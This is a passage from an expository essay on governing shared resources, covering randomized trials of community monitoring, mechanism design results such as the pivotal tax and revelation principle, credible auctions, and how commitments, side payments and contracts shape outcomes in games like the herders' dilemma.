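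Poor outcomes can also lead people to add enforcement. Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that guarded forests in the Indian Himalaya were in worse condition than unguarded ones, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was in trouble.

Statistical controls partly address the problem of selection. In a 2000 paper, Ostrom reports a study by Wai Fung Lam of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. After adjusting for environmental differences, Lam found that farmer-governed systems were in better repair, delivered more water and grew more food than government-run ones. In laboratory work in 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner avoided selection by creating the groups themselves, but the resource was artificial.

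Randomized trials in real communities offer a stronger test. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports trials that introduced monitoring to 400 randomly chosen communities in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, and compared them with 347 others. The resources were groundwater, surface water and forests. Local monitors were trained and paid, and reported their findings to their neighbours for a year or slightly longer. Most communities adopted monitoring, and on average it reduced resource use and raised users' satisfaction and knowledge by modest amounts. Because the communities were chosen at random, greater trust among the villagers cannot explain the average difference.

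Purohit, in a policy brief of the same title, adds that the effects were largest where overuse was most acute. People's willingness to help protect the resource did not change consistently, rising in Liberia and falling in Peru. In five of the countries, at least 80% of communities monitored in every quarter, but in Brazil far fewer did. According to *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil*, communities were less likely to begin monitoring if their leaders or residents found coordination burdensome, which fits Ostrom's account of why some groups never change their rules.

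The trials support Ostrom's principle of monitoring more than her central claim that players can change their own rules. An outside organization introduced the monitoring and paid for it, and experimenters can't randomly choose which villages come up with a rule themselves. The modest effects may understate what monitoring does in a group that wants it, or they may mean that much of the contrast in the case studies came from the kind of group that adopts monitoring.

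Better rules don't guarantee a better pasture either. In *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia improves resource governance*, Coppock, Crowley and colleagues evaluated a four-year programme that helped cattle owners manage shared grazing land. The programme produced large and lasting improvements on eight of thirteen measures of social life and behaviour, but did not improve the condition of the land or the owners' economic results.

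In Uganda, monitoring may even have moved the damage elsewhere. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) reports on the 110 Ugandan villages in the six-country trial. Most of Ostrom's other principles already held there at least in part, so the trial came close to testing what happens when the missing one, monitoring, is added. Monitoring had no measurable effect on overall forest use. Satellite images suggest that it saved about 450 square metres of forest per village in the monitored areas, although that estimate is fragile. They also suggest that an extra 12,600 square metres disappeared in less closely watched areas nearby, much of it next to neighbouring villages outside the study.

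Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively attribute at least part of this to villagers who feared punishment and cut wood elsewhere. A village's rules can change the game its members play in their own forest and leave neighbouring villages worse off. Ostrom's eighth principle addresses this problem, since only a body that covers both villages can make a rule for both forests.

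## Mechanism design and the choice of rules

A body that set limits on how much wood two neighbouring villages may cut would not know how much each needs. The villagers would know, but each village would have a reason to exaggerate. Mechanism design deals with such problems. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory. Most theorists take an institution and predict its results, while a designer starts with the desired result and looks for an institution that would produce it.

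Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, wanted economists to treat institutions as variables in their models, "even as unknowns". He divided an economy into an environment and a mechanism. The environment is what a designer has to accept, such as people's preferences, resources and the available technology. The mechanism is the game form, which people can alter. Its outcome function assigns a physical result to every combination of strategies. For the herders, the environment includes the grass, the price of cattle and how much each man cares about money. The rule that an overgrazer hands over 2 units is part of the mechanism.

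Maskin points out that a government that knew the best outcome could pass a law ordering it. A designer usually lacks that knowledge, so the mechanism has to draw it out of people who may prefer to hide it. This concern goes back to a 1930s debate in which Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planning could match the market, and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises disagreed. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, credits Hayek with the idea that economists should compare institutions by how well they communicate what scattered individuals know. Hurwicz's framework let economists model a market and a planning board as two mechanisms for the same environment.

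### A tax that makes honesty pay

Suppose three neighbours are considering a shared drain that costs 90. It is worth 50 to the first, 20 to the second and 35 to the third, and each knows only his own figure. The total is 105, so the drain is worth building. If they share the cost in proportion to the values they report, and all report honestly, the first neighbour pays about 43. If he alone reports 36 instead, the reports add up to 91, so the drain is still built and he pays about 36. But if the others also understate their values, the total can fall below 90, and then the drain isn't built. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that every decentralised way of paying for such shared goods would give people a similar reason to misreport their values.

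Most economists agreed with him until Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 found a way round the problem, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) recounts. Under one form of their scheme, the pivotal tax, each neighbour pays an equal share of 30 if the drain goes ahead. Each reports how much he values the drain, and his net benefit is that value minus 30. They build the drain if the net benefits add up to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision also pays a tax equal to the net loss that the change causes the other two.

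| Neighbour | Value | Net benefit | Net benefit of the other two | Tax | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 20 | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Second | 20 | −10 | 25 | 0 | −10 |
| Third | 35 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The other two neighbours would together lose 5 from the drain, so without the first neighbour's report they would not build it. His report changes the decision, so he pays a tax of 5 on top of his share. Neither of the others changes the decision, so neither pays a tax.

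Honest reporting is a dominant strategy here. Let *n* be a neighbour's true net benefit from the drain and *S* the sum of the net benefits the others report. If *S* is negative, he gets nothing if the drain isn't built, and *n* + *S* if his report gets it built and he pays the tax. If *S* is positive, he gets *n* if the drain is built, and −*S* if his report blocks it and he pays the tax. In both cases he prefers the drain exactly when *n* + *S* is above zero, which is also when an honest report gets it built. His report can affect whether he pays the tax, but not its size. Hurwicz called a mechanism incentive compatible if honest reporting serves each participant's own interest.

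The second neighbour pays 30 for something worth 20 to him. He could stop the project only by claiming a value below 5, but he would then owe a tax of 25, so he reports honestly and loses 10. He would be better off staying out, so the scheme needs someone able to make him pay.

The version the Academy describes avoids this by dropping the equal shares. Each neighbour pays the cost of the drain minus what it is worth to the other two, or 35, 5 and 20. Honesty is still a dominant strategy and everybody gains 15, but the payments raise only 60 of the 90 needed. Either someone compels the second neighbour to accept equal shares, or someone outside the group provides the missing 30.

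With equal shares the neighbours collect 95, but sharing the spare 5 among themselves can give one of them a reason to lie. Suppose they agree that the second and third neighbours will split it. If the second falsely claims a value of 10, the drain still goes ahead, but the first neighbour's tax rises from 5 to 15 and the second's half of it from 2.5 to 7.5.

Later economists balanced the budget by requiring only that honesty be each person's best choice on average, given their beliefs about the others, but some people would still rather opt out. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if everyone may refuse, the chance of funding a shared project falls towards zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests that this may partly explain why English villages enclosed their fields and drained their marshes much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity. Ostrom's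 two herders could use a unanimous contract because each knew the other's payoffs and both gained equally from it.

The tax also works only if people can pay in money and if how much they want the drain doesn't depend on how rich they are. Without such conditions, a rule can rarely make honesty a dominant strategy. Gibbard's 1973 theorem on voting, which Mark Satterthwaite also proved in 1975, shows that when at least three options can win, honest voting is dominant for everyone only if one person decides the outcome.

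### What no set of rules can achieve

Hurwicz proved a more general limit in 1972. In an ordinary exchange economy, where people own goods and might gain by trading them, a designer would like honest reporting to be a dominant strategy, nobody to end up worse off than if he had stayed out, and no opportunity for mutual gain to go unused. Hurwicz showed that no mechanism can guarantee all three. So when people have private knowledge, better rules cannot eliminate all waste while keeping the other two properties.

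Economists then asked whether it would help to require only that honesty be best when the other side is honest too. Myerson gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 100 or 20 to the buyer, with equal chances, and each knows only their own value. Both can gain from a sale unless the object is worth 80 to the seller and 20 to the buyer. Suppose a mediator asks for both values and sets the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller whose value is 0 earns 10 or 50 by being honest too, an average of 30. By claiming 80 he earns 90 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 45, so he lies. A buyer whose value is 100 also gains by claiming 20 when the seller is honest. If both lie, they miss the most valuable trade.

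To remove the incentive to lie, the mediator has to prevent some worthwhile trades. In the best plan that treats buyer and seller alike, a seller who values the item at 0 and a buyer who values it at 20 trade at 20, and a seller at 80 and a buyer at 100 trade at 80, but each of these pairs trades only five times in six. A seller whose value is 0 then earns 33.3 on average whether he tells the truth or claims 80, so he has no reason to lie. The plan loses a worthwhile trade in one encounter out of twelve.

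Theorists can use the revelation principle, which several of them discovered independently in the 1970s, to show that no cleverer procedure would lose less, even one with several rounds of haggling. The principle holds that any equilibrium result of a mechanism is also an equilibrium result of a direct mechanism, in which people report what they know and honesty is best for each of them.

The proof uses a mediator. Suppose the buyer and seller haggle under some procedure, and each uses the strategy that is best against the other's. A mediator then offers to haggle for them. Each tells the mediator his value, and the mediator makes the offers that a buyer or seller with that value would have made. If either could gain by lying to the mediator, he could also have gained by haggling as though his value were different, but his strategy was already the best one. Both are therefore honest, and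 the result is the same as before.

Because of this principle, a theorist looking for the best mechanism has to search only the honest direct ones, and that search is often a routine calculation. The theorist can skip it for the herders' meadow, because Ostrom assumes in her table that everyone already knows the payoffs.

### Ruling out the bad equilibria

The revelation principle ensures that honesty is an equilibrium, but the game may have other equilibria, just as two no votes were a second equilibrium in the herders' vote on the fine. In the 1970s, Maskin asked when a designer can find a mechanism whose equilibria all lead to outcomes the designer wants. Economists call this task implementation.

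He illustrates it with an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their rankings of the fuels depend on whether they care mostly about the present or the future.

| | Alice | Bob | The authority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present matters more** | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| **Future matters more** | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

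Alice and Bob know which row is true, but the authority does not. If it asks them, Alice will always give the answer that favours gas and Bob the answer that favours oil, because each has the same preference in both rows. In Maskin's solution, Alice instead chooses Top or Bottom while Bob chooses Left or Right, and the two choices together determine the fuel.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
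| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

If the present matters more, Left is dominant for Bob, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice then chooses Top, because she prefers oil to nuclear, and they get oil. If the future matters more, Bottom is dominant for Alice, Bob responds with Right, and they get gas. Each case has a single equilibrium, which gives the authority the outcome it wants, although the authority never learns which case holds.

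This can work only if the goal satisfies a condition now known as Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the designer wants some outcome in one state of the world, and in another state that outcome has not fallen below anything in anyone's ranking. The designer must then want it in the second state too. In symbols, let *f*(*θ*) be the set of outcomes wanted in state *θ*, and *u*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*) the payoff of person *i* from outcome *a*. The condition is that if *a* belongs to *f*(*θ*), and if for every person *i* and outcome *b*

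*u*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*, *θ*) implies *u*ᵢ(*a*, *θ*′) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*, *θ*′),

then *a* also belongs to *f*(*θ*′).

This follows from the definition of equilibrium. Suppose some mechanism produces oil in equilibrium in state *θ*. Then nobody can get an outcome they prefer to oil by switching strategy alone. If oil has not fallen in anybody's ranking in state *θ*′, this remains true, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium and still produce oil. A designer who wants nuclear power in *θ*′ cannot get rid of that equilibrium.

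Maskin also proved a near converse. With at least three people, a designer can implement any monotonic goal that also meets a condition he calls no veto power, which requires an outcome to count as desirable if everyone, except possibly one person, ranks it first. The task is harder with only Alice and Bob, because a mechanism has to punish whoever departs from the agreed strategy, and it may be hard to tell which of them did.

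These general mechanisms are hard to imagine in use because each participant has to report everybody's preferences, not just their own. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, object that one person's small mistake can lead to a very bad result, and that in one such mechanism a participant who plays his part correctly can still lose everything he owns. They also point out that real designers seldom know which equilibrium their rules will produce. The delegates who wrote the United States constitution argued less about which results they wanted than about which results different rules would produce.

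### Promises from an outsider

A designer in this theory may choose any game form, but most people have less power than that. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outsider who cannot ban a strategy, change a rule or collect a fine, such as a network manager who cannot rewrite the protocols that computers use. The outsider can only promise to pay players if particular outcomes occur, and the players trust the promise.

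They show that the cost of getting players to choose a combination of strategies *z* is the most that each could gain by departing from *z* alone, added up over all the players:

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ max [*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ)],

where *z*₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies and the maximum runs over every strategy *x*ᵢ open to player *i*. In the herders' game, a herder who leaves mutual restraint gains 11 − 10 = 1, so the outsider pays 1 per herder, or 2 each season. He promises each herder 1 for restraint if his partner also restrains, and 2 if his partner overgrazes. Restraint then earns 11 against 11 for overgrazing beside a restrained partner, and 1 against 0 beside an overgrazer. It is never worse and sometimes better, which is enough on their assumption that players avoid dominated strategies. Both herders restrain, so the promise of 2 to a lone restrainer never falls due.

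An outsider who promises payments can steer players to an equilibrium the game already has without paying anything, but cannot create a new equilibrium for free. In one example, two users choose between a fast server and a slow one. A user alone on the fast server gets 6 and one alone on the slow server gets 4, while two users who share get 3 each on the fast server or 2 each on the slow one. The outsider promises the first user 10 if both pick the fast server, and the second user 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast server becomes dominant for the first user and the slow one for the second, so they choose different servers and the outsider pays nothing.

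A fine can also change the equilibrium, as it did for the herders. If the temptation to overgraze rose from 1 to 3, the outsider's payment would rise to 3 per herder, while a fine above 3 would still cost nothing if the herders obeyed the rule. But a fine requires the power to take money from people, while a promise requires only money and a reputation for paying. The players can also promise payments to one another, but this creates other problems because they choose their promises strategically too.

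### Designers who break their own rules

Threats and promises work only if people believe them, and the designer may have reasons not to carry them out. Designers also have their own goals. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) warns that those with the power to choose an institution may not choose an efficient one. For example, suppose a seller has no use for an object and knows only that each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The auction that raises the most money on average has a minimum price of 50. With two bidders, the object goes unsold a quarter of the time, even though both would have paid something for it.

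In the pivotal tax example, the first neighbour pays 5 because the organiser tells him that the other two would lose 5 from the drain. An organiser who pockets the tax could instead say that they would lose 19, and charge him 19. The neighbour would still gain 1, and he could not detect the lie without checking with the others. In Hurwicz's terms, the organiser would have made a move that the true game allows but the legal game does not.

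*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li 2020) studies this kind of cheating by auctioneers who communicate with each bidder privately. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Honest bidding is dominant, as in the pivotal tax, because a bidder's own bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays. But a bidder who offers $100 and receives a bill for $99 cannot know whether anyone else bid $99. Akbarpour and Li call a mechanism credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any deviation that no single bidder could detect.

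A first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid, is credible because the bidder knows what he owes. Bidding one's full value is not a dominant strategy, though, because a winner who does so gains nothing. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. Staying in until the price reaches one's value is a dominant strategy, and an auctioneer who invents a rival bid risks driving away the real bidder. However, the auctioneer has to go back to the bidders repeatedly.

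| Auction | Each bidder acts once | Honest bidding is dominant | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction that maximises the seller's revenue can have all three properties, provided that only winners pay and the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution. They give real examples of cheating. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out fake bids, and some sellers of online advertising have raised their minimum price after seeing the bids. One Connecticut auctioneer admitted charging an elderly customer the full amount of his mail bid on every lot.

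More recent work finds that a seller can manipulate even a first-price auction. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which two bidders each value an object at 1 or 2, with equal chances, and only the seller knows whether parting with it costs her 0 or 0.7. The most profitable first-price auction accepts bids of 1 or 5/3 if her cost is 0, and only a bid of 2 if her cost is 0.7. Suppose her cost is 0 and the first bidder offers 5/3. She can tell the second bidder that she will accept nothing below 2. Half the time he pays 2, and otherwise she sells to the first bidder for 5/3, so she averages about 1.83 instead of 1.67. Neither bidder can detect the lie. But bidders who expect it will bid less from the start, so the seller earns less than she would if she could commit to the rules.

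Banchio and colleagues prove that when the seller's cost can take any value in a range, no auction in which each bidder acts once can be both credible and as profitable as possible. The ascending auction can be both, because a seller who has learned that one bidder will pay a high price still does best by letting the others try to outbid that bidder. The first-price auction becomes credible again if the seller publicly announces her minimum price, though she might still make a deal with one bidder before the announcement.

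Openness would also help the three neighbours. If they wrote down their values and opened the papers together, the organiser could not misreport them, but everyone would see what the others had written. Cryptography offers a partial substitute, since bidders can publish sealed bids and open them later. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), one such auction maximises revenue, makes honesty a dominant strategy and is credible, even with several winners. This holds only under conditions on the bidders' values and on which bidders can win together. If the second condition fails, the auction is no longer credible.

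Designers can also follow the rules this year, then exploit what they learned when they set next year's rules. Suppose the neighbours plan a second drain, and the organiser intends to base its cost shares on this year's reports. The first neighbour now has a reason to understate his 50. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026) recounts that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 that the standard revelation principle fails when the designer cannot commit. The mediator in the principle's proof uses a person's secret only to play his strategy for him, but a designer who is not bound by a commitment will use it for other purposes.

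The principle survives in a modified form. According to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Laura Doval and Vasiliki Skreta showed in 2022 that a theorist can restrict attention to mechanisms whose output records what the designer will come to believe about the participant. The analysis then accounts for the designer's later temptations. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) proves that any payoff available under full commitment also results from some equilibrium under partial commitment, although the players may settle on a different equilibrium.

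A designer's ability to commit is of little use if others cannot see it. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies contracts in which only the person offering the terms knows how far she can bind herself, and finds that the outcome falls to what the type with the least commitment power could achieve. By the same reasoning, herders may still overgraze when an outsider fully intends to pay them 1 each, if they cannot distinguish him from someone who would not pay.

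One response is to have someone else run the mechanism. The 2026 paper on aftermarket collaboration considers a seller who cannot commit to how hard she will work for the buyer after the sale, and has a trustworthy mediator run the auction and control what she learns. This arrangement depends on the mediator's conduct. In Myerson's trading example, if the mediator told a seller whose value is 0 that the buyer had reported 100, she could claim a value of 80 and earn 66.7 on average instead of 50.

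The same difficulty arises at the top of a state, where nobody can hire a mediator. High officials can do great damage by abusing their power. In a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, Myerson (2009) argues that only the promise of large future rewards can deter them. But the leader will be tempted to break that promise once the officials have done their work, so they need some reason to believe that he can't.

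## Binding agreements made by the players themselves

Private people can make a promise believable more easily than a head of state can, by signing a contract that a court will enforce. If the herders can do this, they may not need a designer, because each can change the other's incentives by offering his own money.

Binding agreements between players belong to Nash's cooperative games, where an umpire enforces them, so the theorist only has to work out what the players will agree to. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to do this. One starts from axioms, general properties that a solution should have, and shows that only one agreement satisfies them all. The other treats each step of the negotiation as a move in a larger non-cooperative game and looks for that game's equilibrium.

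The herders have 20 to share if they agree to restrain, and nothing if they don't. Nash's axioms pick the split that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If A gets *x*, the product is *x*(20 − *x*), which is greatest at 10 each. For the other route, suppose that each herder writes down a demand, and both get what they ask for if the demands add up to 20 or less, and otherwise get nothing. Demands of 10 and 10 are an equilibrium, but so are 15 and 5, since the herder who asked for 5 would get nothing if he asked for more. Theorists have therefore looked for procedures that single out one split. Serrano (2020) surveys this research, known as the Nash programme, and cites a model in which people make mistakes in stating their demands and the result approaches Nash's split as the mistakes shrink. Other procedures lead to other splits, so the rules of the negotiation matter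 even when any agreement the players sign is binding.

In the Nash programme, the players' own bargaining determines the terms of an agreement. An outside enforcer is often still needed, because after the herders have agreed on 10 each, somebody has to stop them from overgrazing.

### Commitment as a move

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how people can bind themselves, a central question of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the game theorist Reinhard Selten observed in 1964 that the general cooperative approach had assumed that such problems did not arise.

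Schelling treats a commitment as a move that changes the game. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000, and the seller would accept that price if she had no hope of getting more. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. If the seller knows about the bet, she has to take $16,000 or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by making it worse for himself to pay more.

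A contract binds someone only as long as the other parties to it refuse to release him. The third person in this bet wins nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, so he would gain by accepting a small sum from the seller to release the buyer.

A promise can also help the person who receives it. In one of Schelling's examples, the witness to a crime wants to be able to promise silence, because a criminal who can't rely on him may kill him. The herders have the same problem in a milder form, since each would hold back if he could count on being paid for it.

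### Paying each other to hold back

Suppose each herder signs a promise before the season to pay the other an amount *t* if the other restrains. If *t* is 2, the payoffs are as follows.

| | B restrains | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 1, 9 |
| **A overgrazes** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

If one player restrains, the other earns 10 by restraining and 11 − *t* by overgrazing. If one player overgrazes, the other earns −1 + *t* by restraining and 0 by overgrazing. Restraint is therefore dominant for any *t* above 1, the same threshold as for the fine. If both restrain, the two payments cancel and each player keeps 10.

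But the herders choose their promises, and each would like to promise less. If B promises 2, A can promise 1.1. Both still restrain, and A earns 10 + 2 − 1.1 = 10.9 while B earns 9.1. B has the same incentive, so promises above 1 can't last. At exactly 1, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, but each herder earns the same whether he restrains or overgrazes.

Jackson and Wilkie give a general test for whether promises can be part of an equilibrium. They define a player's solo payoff as what he could secure if he alone could make promises. With two players, an outcome can't last if it gives either of them less than his solo payoff. If only one herder could make promises, he would do best to pay the other just over 1 to hold back and then overgraze himself, which would earn him almost 11 − 1 = 10. Mutual restraint gives each herder 10, so it just passes. It also passes their full test,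 which takes account of the promises needed to hold the outcome in place. The old equilibrium, in which there are no promises and both herders overgraze, fails because either could raise his profit from 0 to nearly 10 by paying the other to hold back.

This no longer works after a small change in the payoffs, such as a lone overgrazer earning 12 instead of 11. If both herders promised 2, restraint would still never be worse than overgrazing and would sometimes be better. But when B promises 2, A now does better by promising B 1.1 for each herder who restrains, including A himself, than by promising 2 in return.

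| | B restrains | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9.8, 10.2 | −0.1, 11.1 |
| **A overgrazes** | 10.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

By promising to pay B for A's own restraint, A would hand back more than half of B's payment of 2. That would leave A only 0.9 for restraining, which is too little to make it worthwhile. Overgrazing is now dominant for A, and B does slightly better by restraining than by overgrazing too. A earns 10.9 instead of 10, B earns almost nothing, and the meadow yields 11 instead of 20. Either herder could secure nearly 11 this way, and 20 is not enough to give both that much, so no promises that lead to mutual restraint can be an equilibrium.

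Jackson and Wilkie use the same method in an example about two people who can each contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute, but could secure 3 by being the only one to make promises. When Jackson and Wilkie add 1 to every payoff except that of a lone free-rider, the efficient outcome becomes possible, although both players still rank the four outcomes in the same order. Knowing that a game is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not enough to tell whether contracts will solve it.

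Jackson and Wilkie's 2005 result surprised people because the players in their model know everything about the game, pay nothing to write contracts and never break one. Ronald Coase had argued in 1960 that people would bargain their way to an efficient result under such conditions. In the model, they do when only one side can harm the other, as with a steel mill and a laundry. Bargaining can fail when both sides act, because each uses promises to steer the other. Earlier studies of matching offers, in which one donor promises to add to another's gift, had found efficient results partly because they allowed only payments in proportion to the other person's gift. If people had been free to write other contracts, they would have done so, and total giving would have fallen.

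A third player makes cooperation easier. Suppose one of three herders promises to pay each of the others 100 if he overgrazes. If he had only one partner, that partner could cancel the promise by offering the 100 back. With two partners, the one who wants to cancel it has to offer 200 but would receive only 100. Players can therefore commit themselves, and Jackson and Wilkie prove that this makes possible any combination of strategies that leaves everyone at least as well off as some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Two herders could do the same by bringing in a third person who only holds their deposits. However, the proof assumes that players don't act as a group, since all the others together could still undo one player's promise.

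### Promises that work as threats

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example of a harmful promise that costs its maker nothing, using a lopsided game of Chicken in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

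The total payoff is highest, at 3, when driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight. Driver 1 gets only 1 from that outcome and would get 2 if he went straight and driver 2 swerved. He therefore promises to pay 20 to driver 2 if he swerves and driver 2 goes straight, a promise that works in the same way as the house buyer's bet. That outcome would now leave him with −19, which is worse than a crash, so going straight becomes his dominant strategy. Driver 2 sees this and swerves. Driver 1 gets his favourite outcome, the total falls to 2, and he never has to pay the 20.

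An offer can also serve as extortion. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) describes a game between a row player and a column player whose only equilibrium gives each of them 10. The column player demands 3 from the row player and threatens, if he refuses, to pay him 2 every time he picks the top row. That bonus would make the top row dominant for him, the column player would adjust, and he would end with 6. He therefore pays the 3 and keeps 7, and the column player's income rises from 10 to 13. Outsiders can run the same scheme. In simulations, players who learned by trial and error did not always reach the predicted result, and in those cases an outsider would have done better to make no offer.

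### Small steps and unanimous consent

Driver 1's promise worked because it was large enough to eliminate the outcome he disliked at once. Geffner and colleagues therefore limit the size of promises. In each round of their procedure, every player may promise payments that depend on the outcome, up to a small cap. The payments can go to other players or to nobody, in which case the money is lost. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the negotiation ends and the players play the game with all the promises made so far in force.

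Geffner and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0, and if their choices differ, each loses 2. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. That outcome has the highest total, but player 2 has to be compensated. They argue that with one unlimited round of promises, player 1 would offer as little as possible. An offer of 1 is enough to make B a best reply for player 2 when player 1 chooses B, but player 2 would then lose 2 and be worse off than with no deal.

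With a cap of 1, player 1 can add 1 to the offer in each of six rounds, until the players get 4 and 3. If player 1 stops early or tries something else, player 2 ends the negotiation and both choose A, which gives them 0. That threat is credible because a player who is the only one to leave A loses 2, and one player can't make up for that loss in a single round.

The method also works for the herders when a lone overgrazer earns 12. In each round, both men pledge to give up another quarter of a unit if they overgraze beside a restrained partner. After nine rounds a lone overgrazer would earn 9.75, less than the 10 he gets by restraint, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual overgrazing also remains an equilibrium throughout, because a man who restrains alone still loses 1. To bribe B to restrain while A overgrazes, A would have to offer more than 1, but the cap allows him only a quarter.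 B sees the attempt and stops the talks, and both earn nothing.

Geffner and colleagues prove this in general for any finite game. Take a Nash equilibrium *σ* that gives each player *i* the payoff *u*ᵢ(*σ*), and let *W* be the largest total payoff in the game. Choose any division *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ of that total such that

*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ = *W*, and *x*ᵢ > *u*ᵢ(*σ*) for every player *i*.

Then for some cap above zero, the procedure has an equilibrium in which each player gets exactly *x*ᵢ. The theorem requires *σ* to be non-degenerate, meaning that the options a player leaves unused are strictly worse than those he uses, and that the payoffs uniquely determine any probabilities with which players randomise. Slight changes in the payoffs therefore can't eliminate the equilibrium.

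Without that condition, the procedure can make things worse. In another of their games, both players get 5 in an equilibrium, but each would do equally well by switching. No matter how small the cap is, player 1 can break the tie with one promise, stop the negotiation, and force an outcome that gives him at least 9 and player 2 only 2.

The proof also gives no simple formula for how small the cap must be, and a smaller cap means more rounds. It shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Players might disagree about which division to aim for, or stop immediately. Geffner and colleagues reply that players could agree on a default such as equal shares, and that bad equilibria can't be far from the original ones, since anyone can leave after the first capped round. They concede that this doesn't guarantee players will find the good equilibrium.

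Another difficulty is that the cap and the vote are rules the players did not choose. A herder who wants to promise more than a quarter of a unit could sign a separate contract outside the procedure. Jackson and Wilkie similarly point out that a two-sided agreement may need a clause forbidding any other contract between the parties, because otherwise either party could undo it with a new offer. The remedy therefore needs a court that enforces some promises and refuses to enforce others.

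### Contracts that destroy value

*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) describes "losing contracts", in which anyone who defects gives up part of his own payoff and nobody receives it. Fligler's example is the original story of the two prisoners. If neither confesses, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. They agree in advance that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. A prisoner who confesses alone now serves six years instead of none, and if both confess, each serves eleven, so silence is the dominant strategy.

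Fligler sets the loss at the most a player could gain by defecting, plus a margin, which he puts at 1 by convention. For the herders this gives 1 + 1 = 2, so they would be voluntarily accepting Ostrom's fine of 2. Their only decision is whether to sign. If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is a dominant strategy. But if one herder refuses, the other's signature has no effect, so two refusals are still an equilibrium, as in the herders' vote on the fine.

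In larger groups, Fligler's contracts also hold against coalitions whose members share their gains, provided that full cooperation yields the highest total and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma when some players' options are restricted. But a contract that destroys value is open to the same objection as the house buyer's bet. Once a herder has overgrazed, nobody gains from destroying his 2 units, and he would pay something to have the contract cancelled.

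### Guarantees and advice

Payments can also make advice believable. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies situations where one person has information and another has to decide, such as a shopkeeper and a customer. Suppose a product is equally likely to be sound or defective. It is worth 10 to the customer if it is sound and costs him 20 if it is defective, and the shopkeeper earns 4 on any sale. The customer would lose 5 on average, so he doesn't buy. The shopkeeper's advice doesn't help him, because she would recommend the product either way.

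Now she guarantees to pay the customer 5 if the product proves defective. She would lose 5 − 4 = 1 by selling a defective product, so she recommends only sound ones, and he can safely follow her advice. The guarantee covers only a quarter of his loss, but it works because it exceeds her gain from the sale. In this equilibrium he earns 5 on average and she earns 2, and she never pays out. There is still another equilibrium in which he ignores her recommendations and buys nothing.

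The customer can also make promises, such as a tip to a repair technician who would earn more by selling a replacement. Geffner finds that the result depends on who promises first.

| Order of promises | Worst equilibrium | Is an efficient equilibrium always available? |
|---|---|---|
| Informed party first | total as high as the best single action, taken regardless of the facts | no |
| Both at once | can be worse than every equilibrium without promises | no |
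| Deciding party first | can be worse than without promises | yes |

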